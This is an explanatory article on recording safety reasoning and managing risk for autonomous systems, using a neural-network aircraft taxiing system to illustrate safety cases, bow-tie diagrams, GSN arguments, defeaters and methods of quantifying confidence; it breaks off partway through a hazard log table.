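# Recording Safety Reasoning and Managing Risk in the Assurance of Autonomous Systems

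## What it means to record safety reasoning and manage risk

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that deals with whether a system is safe enough to use and how engineers can know. They record why they believe the system is safe, and they manage its risk by looking for what could go wrong, adding protective measures and monitoring how well those measures work. The nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation industries have done both for decades. Autonomous systems make this work harder because part of their behaviour comes from training data rather than an engineer's specification.

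### An aircraft that taxis itself

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centerline without a pilot steering. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the system's neural network, TaxiNet. The network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline (the heading error).

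A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule for one version of the problem, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 metres per second down a runway at Grant County International Airport:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track position, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. The minus signs make the steering turn the aircraft back toward the line. An engineer can check this rule by hand, but nobody can check the network that way. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes one with around a hundred layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The network is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. The set of training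 images is finite, and nothing guarantees accurate estimates when the light, weather or camera differs from the training conditions.

The harm to avoid is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Staying near the centerline makes that less likely, so the developers limit the aircraft's distance from it. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) uses a limit of 1.5 metres, which Boeing required. Asaadi and colleagues use 2 metres, which their industrial partners worked out with professional pilots. The problem has become a standard test case, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses it.

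Someone must decide whether such an aircraft may operate. That person needs a record of the risks and a record of the reasons.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) examines the risks in one scenario, in which an aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway without crosswind. A system's *operational design domain* is the full set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A *hazard* is a state or event that can lead to harm if nothing stops it. Here, the hazard is an offset from the centerline beyond the allowed limit. Two of its many possible causes are a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centerline and centerline markings that the camera cannot see.

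*Barriers* are measures that stop a cause from becoming a hazard, or a hazard from becoming harm. Denney and Pai place four barriers before the hazard: runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the network. They place emergency braking after it. A *bow tie diagram* traces the paths from the causes through the hazard to the consequences and shows the barriers on each path. The *safety architecture* combines all such scenarios into one model, which engineers use to calculate risk. In the example, the barriers reduce the probability of an overrun from the most frequent of five classes to the second rarest, but don't change its severity.

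Whether that is enough depends on the *target level of safety*, the highest accepted probability of a given harm per unit of operation. Denney and Pai use one overrun per million taxi operations as an illustration and leave aside how an authority arrives at such a figure. The calculation also needs each barrier's *integrity*, the probability that it does its job when called on in the stated conditions. (The word can mislead. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, define it the other way round, as the likelihood that a barrier is dangerously compromised.)

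*Safety risk management* means identifying hazards, assessing their risk, reducing it to an accepted level and checking that it stays there. This last step is easy to neglect. Suppose an airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner, and the operator lets the network stay engaged a little longer before failover. No accident follows, so the operator loosens another safety measure. This is called *practical drift*, in which safety measures slacken in daily operation while no accident reveals the increased risk. Engineers watch for it with *safety indicators*, which are measured quantities with a threshold over a stated amount of operation. For perception failover, Denney and Pai derive a threshold of at most two failures in ten taxi operations under the conditions of the scenario.

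An *assurance rationale* records why people should accept a safety claim on the evidence given. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024), a set of slides on NASA's assurance case software, lists what belongs in it. The list includes why a test is relevant, why a hazard analysis is comprehensive, assumptions, the independence of the protective measures, and counterarguments and what the engineers did about them. For the taxiing aircraft, the rationale would have to explain why fog on the camera lens could not cause the runtime monitor and the network to fail together.

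A *safety case* combines the two records into one structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The wider term *assurance case* also covers other properties, such as security.

### Trust and the grounds for it

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude, which a passenger may well form after twenty smooth taxi runs, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people around it. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does what it should and avoids what it should not do when used correctly, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Designers tend to forget the condition about people. A cockpit observer who must brake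 within seconds after hours of uneventful taxiing may fail to do so, however good the brakes are.

A system can be trustworthy even when no one can know that it is. Tate compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry. Tate therefore calls a system "assured" only when the responsible authority has enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. *Justified trust* similarly means reliance based on good evidence and sound reasoning, rather than mere willingness to rely.

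People can become willing to rely on a system for almost any reason. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators, though it might well sway the public. For the same reason, Tate rejects talk of "building in" trust. Design and testing can improve a system, but an authority, an operator and a passenger each need different grounds for relying on it, and someone has to supply those grounds separately.

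ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard quoted in Stroud's *Assurance Cases* (2026), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. In the standard, the argument's role is to explain how the evidence is relevant and why it supports the claim.

### A test result without its reason

The explanation of why evidence is relevant is the easiest part of a safety record to lose. In Denney and Pai's example, which uses invented numbers, engineers run 32 flight tests of a perception failover barrier. The barrier works in 24 of them, which gives an estimated integrity of 0.75. Denney and Pai state that the safety case must argue, with evidence, that the tests represent real operations before the estimate can be applied to those operations.

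Suppose the project keeps the spreadsheet but loses the argument behind it. Two years later, the operator wants to taxi on dry mornings as well, and the spreadsheet still shows 24 out of 32. If the test team chose wet runways at dusk because it judged them the hardest conditions, 0.75 may be a cautious estimate for a dry morning. If it chose them because the runway was free at that hour, the figure gives little guidance about mornings. Nobody can tell which reason applied, so the operator cannot use the figure to decide whether to taxi on dry mornings.

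In a flight simulator, Asaadi and colleagues measured how often a network's estimate revealed a violation when the aircraft had actually exceeded the 2-metre limit. One network revealed 95 percent of violations in clear weather at 7:30 in the morning. Another, with different training data, revealed 1 percent under an overcast sky at 12:15. The second network produced no false alarms, so a file that recorded only its false alarms would show a perfect result.

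Training only in clear weather is not enough to explain the second network's result. It revealed just 20 percent on a clear day at 11:45, although its training data included clear mornings. An engineer who had written "valid for clear mornings" beside its test results would have recorded a plausible but wrong reason. Even when a recorded reason is wrong, it gives the next engineer something to check.

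### Where the two practices came from

The practice of recording reasons grew out of planning. In the 1960s Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised the issue-based information system, a way of setting out contested public decisions, and described it in a 1970 working paper. Participants write down an issue, the possible positions on it, and the arguments for and against each position. The system was first used on paper, in two government agencies and a university. By the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and coworkers had turned it into a graphical computer tool for software design.

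The field that followed is called design rationale, after the documented reasons behind a design decision, including the alternatives and trade-offs that the designers weighed. In the taxiing project, for example, Asaadi and colleagues treat the aircraft as no longer safely on course once their model gives at least a 30 percent probability that it has exceeded the limit. They chose that threshold on engineering judgement, to balance the danger of an overrun against the drawbacks of stopping too often. Someone who knew the threshold but not the reasons for it might lower it to improve safety, and make the aircraft stop too often to be usable.

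*Rationale capture*, the work of recording reasons, assumptions, alternatives and doubts, has always been burdensome. Using a format strict enough for a computer to process interrupts the designers and produces records that are hard for people to read. Reconstructing the reasons afterwards avoids the interruption, but it takes a lot of work and introduces the biases of whoever does it.

Safety cases, by contrast, grew out of accidents and the law. The practice goes back to the British nuclear industry of the 1950s. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the later Act of 1965.

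For about two hundred years, lawmakers regulated other British industries through detailed rules, usually added after something went wrong. John Rushby of the research institute SRI gives a typical example from Hartley Colliery, where a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated. The law then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. A mine owner could obey that rule without understanding it. Stroud describes how the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set the goal of safe activity and left the means open. Because operators choose the means under this approach, they have to justify them.

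The 1974 Act did not require a safety case. According to Risktec, safety cases spread to other major hazards because of the industrial accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, and the European legislation that followed. In 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended in 1990 that offshore installations have safety cases. Their operators must now show that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable.

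Designers record design rationale while they are still choosing between options, and the record has a place for arguments against each one. A safety case comes later, to justify a conclusion to an authority, and its writers want that conclusion accepted. Rushby warns of confirmation bias here, the tendency to seek support for a belief and overlook what would refute it. Rushby favours having many reviewers with different points of view search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A defeater for the 24 successful tests might be that every test used the same freshly painted runway.

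### Joining the argument to the risk model

A safety case can describe hazards in one chapter and argue for safety in another, with little to keep the two consistent. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, have spent years connecting them. Their paper *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* moves from hazard analysis to a bow tie diagram and then to a structured argument, which serves as the central record of risk management. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, a 2018 conference abstract from the team, explains that arguments capture the rationale and give the qualitative justification, while the safety architecture gives a quantitative basis for assessing risk. The team has used both in safety cases for drone flights that US regulators approved.

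The 2024 paper shows how recording safety reasoning and managing risk fit together. Its argument starts at the harm and works backwards through the bow-tie diagram. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim is that the risk of leaving the side of the runway meets the accepted level. That claim holds if emergency braking works and the aircraft rarely exceeds its allowed offset. The offset claim holds if the four earlier barriers work and if controller malfunctions and invisible markings are as rare as the engineers assumed. Every barrier and cause in the diagram has its own claim in the argument. The 24 successful tests therefore appear both in the architecture, as a probability of 0.75 attached to perception failover, and in the argument, as evidence, where someone must explain why they support the claim.

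Denney and Pai also sketch a formal test of whether an argument and its measurements match. One operation extracts all the measurable quantities from an argument, and another wraps a set of measurements in a skeleton argument. Wrapping measurements and then extracting them must return exactly the same measurements. But extracting an argument's quantities and then wrapping them may produce a poorer argument than the original, because an argument can contain reasoning that the measurements don't capture. The lost spreadsheet argument is an example, since its reasoning cannot be rebuilt from the numbers.

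The framework has only a preliminary tool so far. Its numerical examples are illustrative, and its notion of consistency does not yet cover changes to the architecture, such as replacing a barrier. The framework makes gaps in the safety reasoning easier to find, but it cannot supply good reasons that the engineers don't have.

### What could count as evidence

Whether these practices lead to justified trust is an open empirical question. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* lists, among the matters to settle, which research methods could produce evidence that safety cases work. Regulators can spread a method by requiring it, whether or not it prevents accidents, so popularity does not show that safety cases work. *Safety cases: success or failure?* nevertheless takes their spread into new fields as a sign of their worth.

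Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how far five independent barriers reduce a risk, but not that the barriers on a real aircraft are independent. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of recorded reasons by giving them to one group of engineers and not to another, but only on tasks small enough for an experiment. Case reports show that a team managed to build a safety case for a real system. The people who built it often write the reports, as with much of the NASA work, and the reports seldom include a comparison.

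Surveys and interviews show what practitioners do and what they believe helps, but those beliefs may be wrong. Accident investigations can trace a failure to the missing reason or broken barrier in more detail than any other method. But because they start from accidents, they leave out systems where the same flaw did no harm.

Observation in service comes closest to measuring safety, but it requires a great deal of operation. At a rate of one overrun per million taxi runs, a million runs would produce one overrun on average. Even a good record does not show what caused it. Rushby calls civil airliners extraordinarily safe but concedes that "we do not really know why" present practices are effective. Regulatory decisions show what argument and evidence an authority accepted, and under which restrictions. They are evidence of justified trust only to the extent that the authority examined the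 reasons and could have refused approval.

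## The theory of safety arguments

### From evidence to claim

A safety claim is mostly about the future, so it extends beyond the past tests recorded in a log. In Denney and Pai's example, the log covers 32 flight tests of perception failover, while the claim covers every later taxi run in similar conditions.

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of the step from evidence to conclusion. The *claim* is the statement that someone wants others to accept, here that perception failover works in low visibility. The *grounds* are the facts that support it, such as the 24 successes in 32 tests. The *warrant* is the general rule that permits the step from grounds to claim. For the aircraft, it might be that a barrier works about as often in service as it did in tests under the same conditions. *Backing* supports the warrant, and could be weather and runway records that show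 the test conditions matched those of normal operation. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant fails, such as runway markings that are more worn than they were in the tests. A *qualifier* is a word such as "probably" that limits the strength of the claim.

People tend to state the claim and the grounds but not the warrant. The project that kept only its spreadsheet, for example, had a record of its grounds but not of its warrant.

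### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) turns an argument into a diagram. Researchers at the University of York began developing it in the early 1990s, under Toulmin's influence. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club. It has six core elements:

- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim.
- A strategy, a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.
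- A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence.
- A context element gives the scope or the definitions that a reader needs to interpret a claim.
- An assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement that the authors deliberately leave without support.
- A justification, an oval marked J, explains why the authors find a claim or a strategy acceptable.

In GSN, solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. Drawing two goals under a third means claiming that the third is true if both of them are. According to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

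The main alternative to GSN is claims-argument-evidence notation (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds the two kinds of diagram very similar apart from their shapes and the direction of the arrows. The methods for using them differ more. An argument node in CAE may contain a long passage on why the evidence supports the claim, whereas a GSN diagram is meant to convey the argument through its structure. CAE offers building blocks for single steps, while GSN offers patterns for whole arguments. Rushby criticizes both for leaving parts of their meaning undefined, so two engineers can interpret the same context element differently without any tool detecting the discrepancy.

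### A fragment for the taxiing aircraft

The fragment below is an argument that the aircraft reliably disengages its perception function in low visibility. The operating conditions and test totals come from Denney and Pai's illustration, and the other details are hypothetical.

| Node | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | In low visibility, perception failover reliably disengages the network when its estimates are unfit for steering |
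| C1 | Context of G1 | Taxiing at 25 knots, at dusk, on a wet runway, without crosswind |
| C2 | Context of G1 | "Reliably" means in at least 75 percent of the cases that call for it |
| S1 | Strategy for G1 | Argue over the two stages of a failover |
| J1 | Justification of S1 | A failover can go wrong only by not noticing the problem or by acting too late |
| G2 | Goal under S1 | The failover notices unfit estimates |
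| G3 | Goal under S1 | Once it has noticed, it disengages the network before the aircraft passes its offset limit |
| Sn1 | Solution for G2 and G3 | Log of 32 flight tests |
| J2 | Justification of G2 and G3 | Why these tests are relevant |
| A1 | Assumption of G2 and G3 | The airport's visibility reading matches what the wing camera can see |

The engineers begin with the wording of the top claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists low visibility, night, rain and crosswinds among the conditions in which the aircraft must taxi without a pilot's input. C1 specifies one combination of these conditions, and the others need their own arguments. C2 replaces a vague word with a number, which must match the 0.75 that the risk model uses for the integrity of this barrier. If the argument supported only 0.6, the calculated risk of an overrun would be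 too low.

The next decision is how to split the claim. Suppose the log shows that in six of the eight failed tests the failover never noticed the bad estimate, and that in the other two it noticed but acted too late. It then noticed in 26 tests out of 32 and acted in time in 24 of those 26:

26/32 × 24/26 = 24/32 = 0.75

The split doesn't change the total, but it shows the engineers where to work, because most of the failures are failures to notice. J1 records why two stages are enough. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the engineers had considered a third way to fail, such as the network disengaging and then switching itself back on. J1 as written doesn't cover that case, so the engineers would have to extend G3 or explain why it cannot happen.

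They could instead have split the claim by cause, with separate goals for fog on the lens, obscured markings and glare. They rejected this because the list of causes has no natural end. But splitting by cause would have shown which causes had few tests. If 30 of the tests involved mist and only two involved obscured markings, the stage-by-stage figures would provide almost no evidence about markings. A later engineer who knows this can reopen the decision when the aircraft moves to an airport with worn paint.

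Core GSN has no element for a rejected alternative. Under SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), an assurance case should still include a history of design decisions, with their rationale and any trade-offs. In this fragment, the discarded split would have to go into J1 or a document that J1 cites.

J2 should record that the tests used the same camera and the same version of the network as the aircraft in service, and that they took place at dusk on wet runways. It should also record how the team chose the evenings. The results are stronger evidence if the team flew on every suitable evening in a season than if it picked evenings when the system seemed to be working well.

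Assumption A1 is different because nobody has shown it to be true. Fog can be patchy, so an instrument beside the runway may be in clear air while the camera is pointed into fog. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer ask about it, but does not make it safer.

### Reasons to doubt

Defeaters differ in what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. Suppose that Denney and Pai's safety indicator allows two failures in the first ten cases that call for the failover, and in early service it fails in five. G1 now looks false, even if every entry in the test log is correct.

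An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Suppose a reviewer watches the cockpit video and sees that in three of the 24 successful tests the safety pilot pressed the disconnect button before the failover acted. That leaves 21 successes in 32 tests, or about 0.66, so the log no longer supports the figure of 0.75. The barrier may still be good enough.

An *undercutting* defeater defeats the inference from the evidence to the claim, though the evidence can be accurate and the claim can even be true. One example is that all the tests took place on one freshly painted runway. The test log is accurate, but it gives little reason to expect the same results on faded markings, which are one of the causes the barrier is meant to address.

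The repairs differ too. After the rebuttal, the engineers must change the aircraft or withdraw the claim. For the undermined log, they need to correct the log and probably run new tests. For the painted runway, they can test on worn markings or restrict the claim to runways with fresh paint.

Some engineers build the whole case out of such doubts. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, engineers list the reasons why the top claim could be false and then try to refute each one. Confidence grows as they eliminate these defeaters, and they can report it as a count, such as seven eliminated out of eight. Searching for reasons the claim could be false is a sensible way to counter confirmation bias, which is central to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases. But the count is hard to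 interpret because it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, changes when someone divides one doubt into three, and leaves out any doubt nobody thought of.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeater cards

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby keep the positive argument and use defeaters to test it, in a method they call Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the standard of *indefeasible* confidence. Developers must consider all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Some doubts may stay open if the developers have identified them and judged that they would not change the decision.

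The method allows only five kinds of step. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, as C2 does for "reliably". *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, as S1 does. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as replacing a claim about a model with one about the real aircraft. *Calculation* derives a value from other values, and *evidence incorporation* brings in an observation. A step may also need a *side-claim*, a condition that must be true for the reasoning to hold. For S1, the side-claim is that the two stages cover every way to fail. The GSN fragment records this as a remark in a justification. In Assurance 2.0 it is a claim that needs its own support, unless it is openly labelled an assumption.

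Evidence normally enters a safety argument in two steps. The first establishes "something measured", and the second turns it into "something useful". For the failover, the measured claim is that it worked in 24 of 32 tests, and the useful claim is that it works in at least 75 percent of cases. The second step looks weak, because a barrier with a true success rate of only 70 percent would still succeed in 24 or more of 32 independent tests about one time in three. A GSN diagram that attaches the log directly to a goal makes this weakness easy to miss.

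In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how a reviewer can attach a doubt to any node of the diagram, even a doubt as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Their software then treats that node, and every claim that depends on it up to the top of the diagram, as unsupported. The developers investigate the doubt and record their findings as a small argument beneath it.

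In the safety pilot example, the video might confirm that the pilot acted first in three tests. The defeater then stands, and the developers must repair the case or the aircraft. They could improve the failover and retest it, or enter a lower integrity in the risk model and accept the higher resulting risk. If the flaw is insignificant, they may instead record it as a residual risk. But if the video shows that the network had already disengaged when the pilot pressed the button, this defeats the defeater and the original claim regains its support. Either way, the developers can keep the exchange as commentary so that later reviewers with the same suspicion can see how it was resolved.

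Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence in a system requires its developers to have a nearly complete understanding of how it works. They leave machine learning to other papers, and nobody has that kind of understanding of a neural network with two million parameters.

Doubts about a safety argument, called defeaters, can be poorly recorded. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 criteria for documenting defeaters from a review of 46 papers. The criteria include who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerns and what risk remains after the repair. The paper turns them into a one-page form with some identifying data and six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

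A card for the painted runway might read as follows. The doubt is about the step from the test log to G2 (what), because invisible markings are one of the causes the barrier must handle (why). A reviewer with experience of airfield maintenance raised it (who). It becomes more serious as paint wears (when), on any runway the airport has not repainted recently (where). Until tests on worn markings are complete, the operator keeps the network off such runways (how). A diagram could hold all this, but Gohar and colleagues cite earlier findings that diagrams with so much detail soon become unwieldy.

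Gohar and colleagues give a worked card for a drone that must detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors gives redundancy. The card records that when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors, and that the drone was late to evade in two of eight test flights. The example also shows the limits of a form, since the challenged claim is labelled G1.2 in the paper's text but C3.2 on the card, the kind of error that cards should prevent. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for harmless doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

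### Whether formal logic helps

True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive step, but only make the conclusion of an inductive step likely. Most safety arguments contain inductive steps, and several researchers have proposed replacing at least some of them with symbolic logic that a computer can check.

Patrick Graydon doubted that formalizing assurance arguments was worth the trouble. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed twenty papers that proposed some kind of formalization and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. A proof checker can catch *formal fallacies*, which are errors in the shape of an argument, such as using the conclusion as a premise. *Informal fallacies* depend on what the words mean, which a proof checker can't check. Graydon illustrates this with a short computer program that has three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank,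 banks are adjacent to rivers, and whatever holds for a kind of thing holds for its members. From these, the program proves that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is beside a river.

The taxiing fragment could go wrong in the same way. In the test plan, "low visibility" may mean a reading on the airport's instrument, while in G1 it may mean that the centerline is barely visible in the camera's images. A proof checker would treat both as one symbol and report no error.

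The errors people make seem to be mostly of this informal kind. Graydon cites an earlier review of three safety arguments that recorded 45 fallacies of seven types, none of them strictly formal. The sample is small, and the reviewers were not looking for formal fallacies in particular, but none of the twenty papers offered any other evidence for the problem that proof checking would solve. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors also need to read the argument, and many of them never learned formal logic. If symbols lead them to misunderstand it more often, formalization could make the system less safe.

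Rushby was among the proponents in Graydon's survey. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, and Rushby reasoned that if machines checked the logic, experts could save their effort for questions that need judgement. Graydon credits Rushby as the only proponent to acknowledge candidly that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

Rushby also has a deeper reason for wanting logic and disliking Toulmin's model. In logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B stand for, so people who accept the premises must accept the conclusion. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may never agree on the premises, and gave up this separation between reasoning and subject matter. Rushby thinks safety engineers should keep it.

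In the Assurance 2.0 version, Bloomfield and Rushby concede a good deal to Graydon. Claims stay in ordinary language. The software checks whether the argument is *valid*, meaning that its pieces connect, and people judge whether it is also *sound*, meaning that its premises are true. Difficult proofs, such as those showing that a program meets its specification, are done elsewhere and enter the case as evidence. But Bloomfield and Rushby insist that every step be deductive. If the subclaims only strongly suggest the conclusion, they argue, then either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a flaw in the system.

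Graydon had already raised the main difficulty with this. An engineer can make the step to safety deductive by changing the premise "we looked for hazards adequately" to "we have identified all hazards". But nobody can be certain of the new premise, so the uncertainty has moved from the inference to the premise.

Both points seem right. Moving the uncertainty is useful when it ends up somewhere visible. The claim that a failover can fail in only two ways was easy to overlook as a remark beside a strategy. When it is stated as a premise, readers are more likely to ask about a network that switches itself back on. Engineers can get this benefit by writing the missing premise in plain words, without a proof checker. The case for symbols is much weaker, at least for the upper parts of an argument, where most of the words refer to runways, weather and people. Experiments are needed to test whether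 engineers find more flaws when they must make each step deductive, as with other questions about notation and bias.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who has read a whole safety argument may still be unsure how confident to be in it. Bloomfield and Rushby give a good reason to express that confidence as a number. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is only about even. To support a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, they would have to test for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. But if they are 95 percent confident beforehand that the system has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make it likely that another 10*n* will follow. A safety argument is the natural source of that prior confidence.

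Rushby (2017) gives a second reason in a set of slides. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level it covers. Meeting fewer objectives presumably gives less confidence, but without some measure nobody can tell how much less.

Many proposals for such a measure use a *Bayesian network*. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain statement and arrows between those that depend on each other. Nodes at the edge receive a probability, and every other node receives a table with its probability for each combination of the nodes that feed into it. For the failover, the analyst might give a probability of 0.9 that the log is accurate and 0.8 that the tests represent real operation. The table might make the claim 95 percent probable if both hold and 50 percent probable otherwise. Both hold with probability 0.9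 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the claim has probability

0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.824

The multiplication is valid only if the two statements are independent, and they aren't if the same careless team planned the tests and kept the log. The other inputs are opinions, and giving them to three decimal places makes them look more precise than they are.

Bayesian probabilities have no separate place for ignorance, since whatever does not count for a claim counts against it. *Dempster–Shafer theory* adds one. In the version that Ayoub and colleagues proposed for safety cases, an analyst divides a total of 1 among three judgements: the evidence is sufficient (S), it is insufficient (I), or the analyst is uncertain (U). Where two independent items *a* and *b* support the same claim, the combined sufficiency is

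S = (SₐS_b + SₐU_b + UₐS_b) / (1 − SₐI_b − IₐS_b)

The numerator is the sum over combinations in which at least one item supports the claim and the other does not contradict it. The denominator is 1 minus the sum over combinations in which the items conflict, so dividing by it excludes those cases and rescales the rest. In one of their examples, a fault analysis scores 0.7 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.2 for uncertainty, and a set of tests scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The numerator is 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66, and the denominator is 1 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.81. The combined score for sufficiency is 0.815, which is higher than either item's score alone.

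Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used a weighted average. For each, they tried to reproduce the published example and then alter it until the result became implausible, keeping the original weights and rules where possible. They obtained implausible results for nine proposals. Two of the others had no published worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable.

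One counterexample uses Ayoub and colleagues' method on a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the design has eliminated the first 20, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. The last hazard has the fault analysis and tests just described, at 0.815. To combine different hazards, the method takes an average, and the published example weights them equally:

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

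Now suppose that someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that its proof does not show what it should. The analyst knows this and lowers that proof's sufficiency from 0.8 to 0.05:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The overall score has hardly changed. Uncertainty is 0.096, far below sufficiency, so the argument is still acceptable by the comparison Ayoub and colleagues used in their own example. Yet the system has a hazard that nobody has shown to be under control.

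The fault lies in the averaging. With 21 equal weights, a drop of 0.75 for one hazard can lower the total by only 0.75/21, or about 0.036, and the more hazards a system has, the less any one of them counts. But a single uncontrolled hazard can be enough for an accident. The result also depends on bookkeeping. If the analysts describe the first 19 hazards as one broad hazard, the system and the evidence stay the same, but the average over three hazards is 0.555. (Graydon and Holloway print 0.079 for this case, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3. The correct figure weakens their claim that the argument would now fail, though not their point that the score depends on how people divide up the hazards.)

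A Bayesian proposal failed in a different way. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the analyst's confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90 percent to 86 percent. An analyst who thought the hazard analysis had almost certainly missed something would not be 86 percent confident that the system was safe.

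These are single cases, chosen to expose flaws, and a method that fails on them might still do well on average. Graydon and Holloway accept this and do not fault the underlying mathematics, but they point out that the proposers had hardly any evidence that their methods perform well. Only two of the twelve proposals came with empirical support. One was an experiment that used the judgements of 31 master's students both to calibrate the method and to test it. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts, after watching a presentation, agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should yet use such a number to decide whether a critical system may operate.

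Bloomfield and Rushby have reviewers first judge whether the argument is sound, and assign probabilities only if it is. Good evidence about one hazard then can't make up for missing evidence about another. This approach deals with both counterexamples. The proof for hazard 20 doesn't support its claim, so the top claim has no support and there is no probability to calculate. In the Bayesian case, the completeness of the hazard analysis would be a side-claim, and an analyst who gave it a 0.1 percent chance of being true could not call the argument sound.

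The answer works because, in both cases, the analyst already knew about the flaw and the calculation hid it. If nobody had noticed the wrong premises in the theorem prover, reviewers would have called the argument sound and then given it a high probability. The inputs would also still be expert opinions, and reviewers would still have to decide how much doubt they can accept about a premise and still count it as true. For the failover, 24 successes in 32 tests would not pass the first stage as support for "at least 75 percent". The engineers would have to run more tests or claim less before anyone calculated confidence in the claim.

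## The theory of risk reduction

*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It is different from confidence, which concerns whether a claim is true. If good evidence shows that an aircraft leaves the runway once in every hundred taxi runs, reviewers should be confident in that claim and refuse to let the aircraft operate.

### From hazard log to residual risk

Denney and colleagues describe the usual order of work in their account of NASA's drone flights. Engineers first describe the system, its boundaries and its intended use. From this description they identify the hazards, the causes of each hazard and the worst credible harm. They estimate the *initial risk*, add barriers if it is too high, and then estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with all the barriers in place. They repeat these steps until the residual risk is acceptable.

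A *hazard log* is the running record of this work. An entry for the taxiing aircraft might look like this, with risk levels and probabilities from Denney and Pai's example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Offset from the centerline beyond the allowed limit |
| Context | 25 knots, dusk, low visibility, wet runway, no crosswind |
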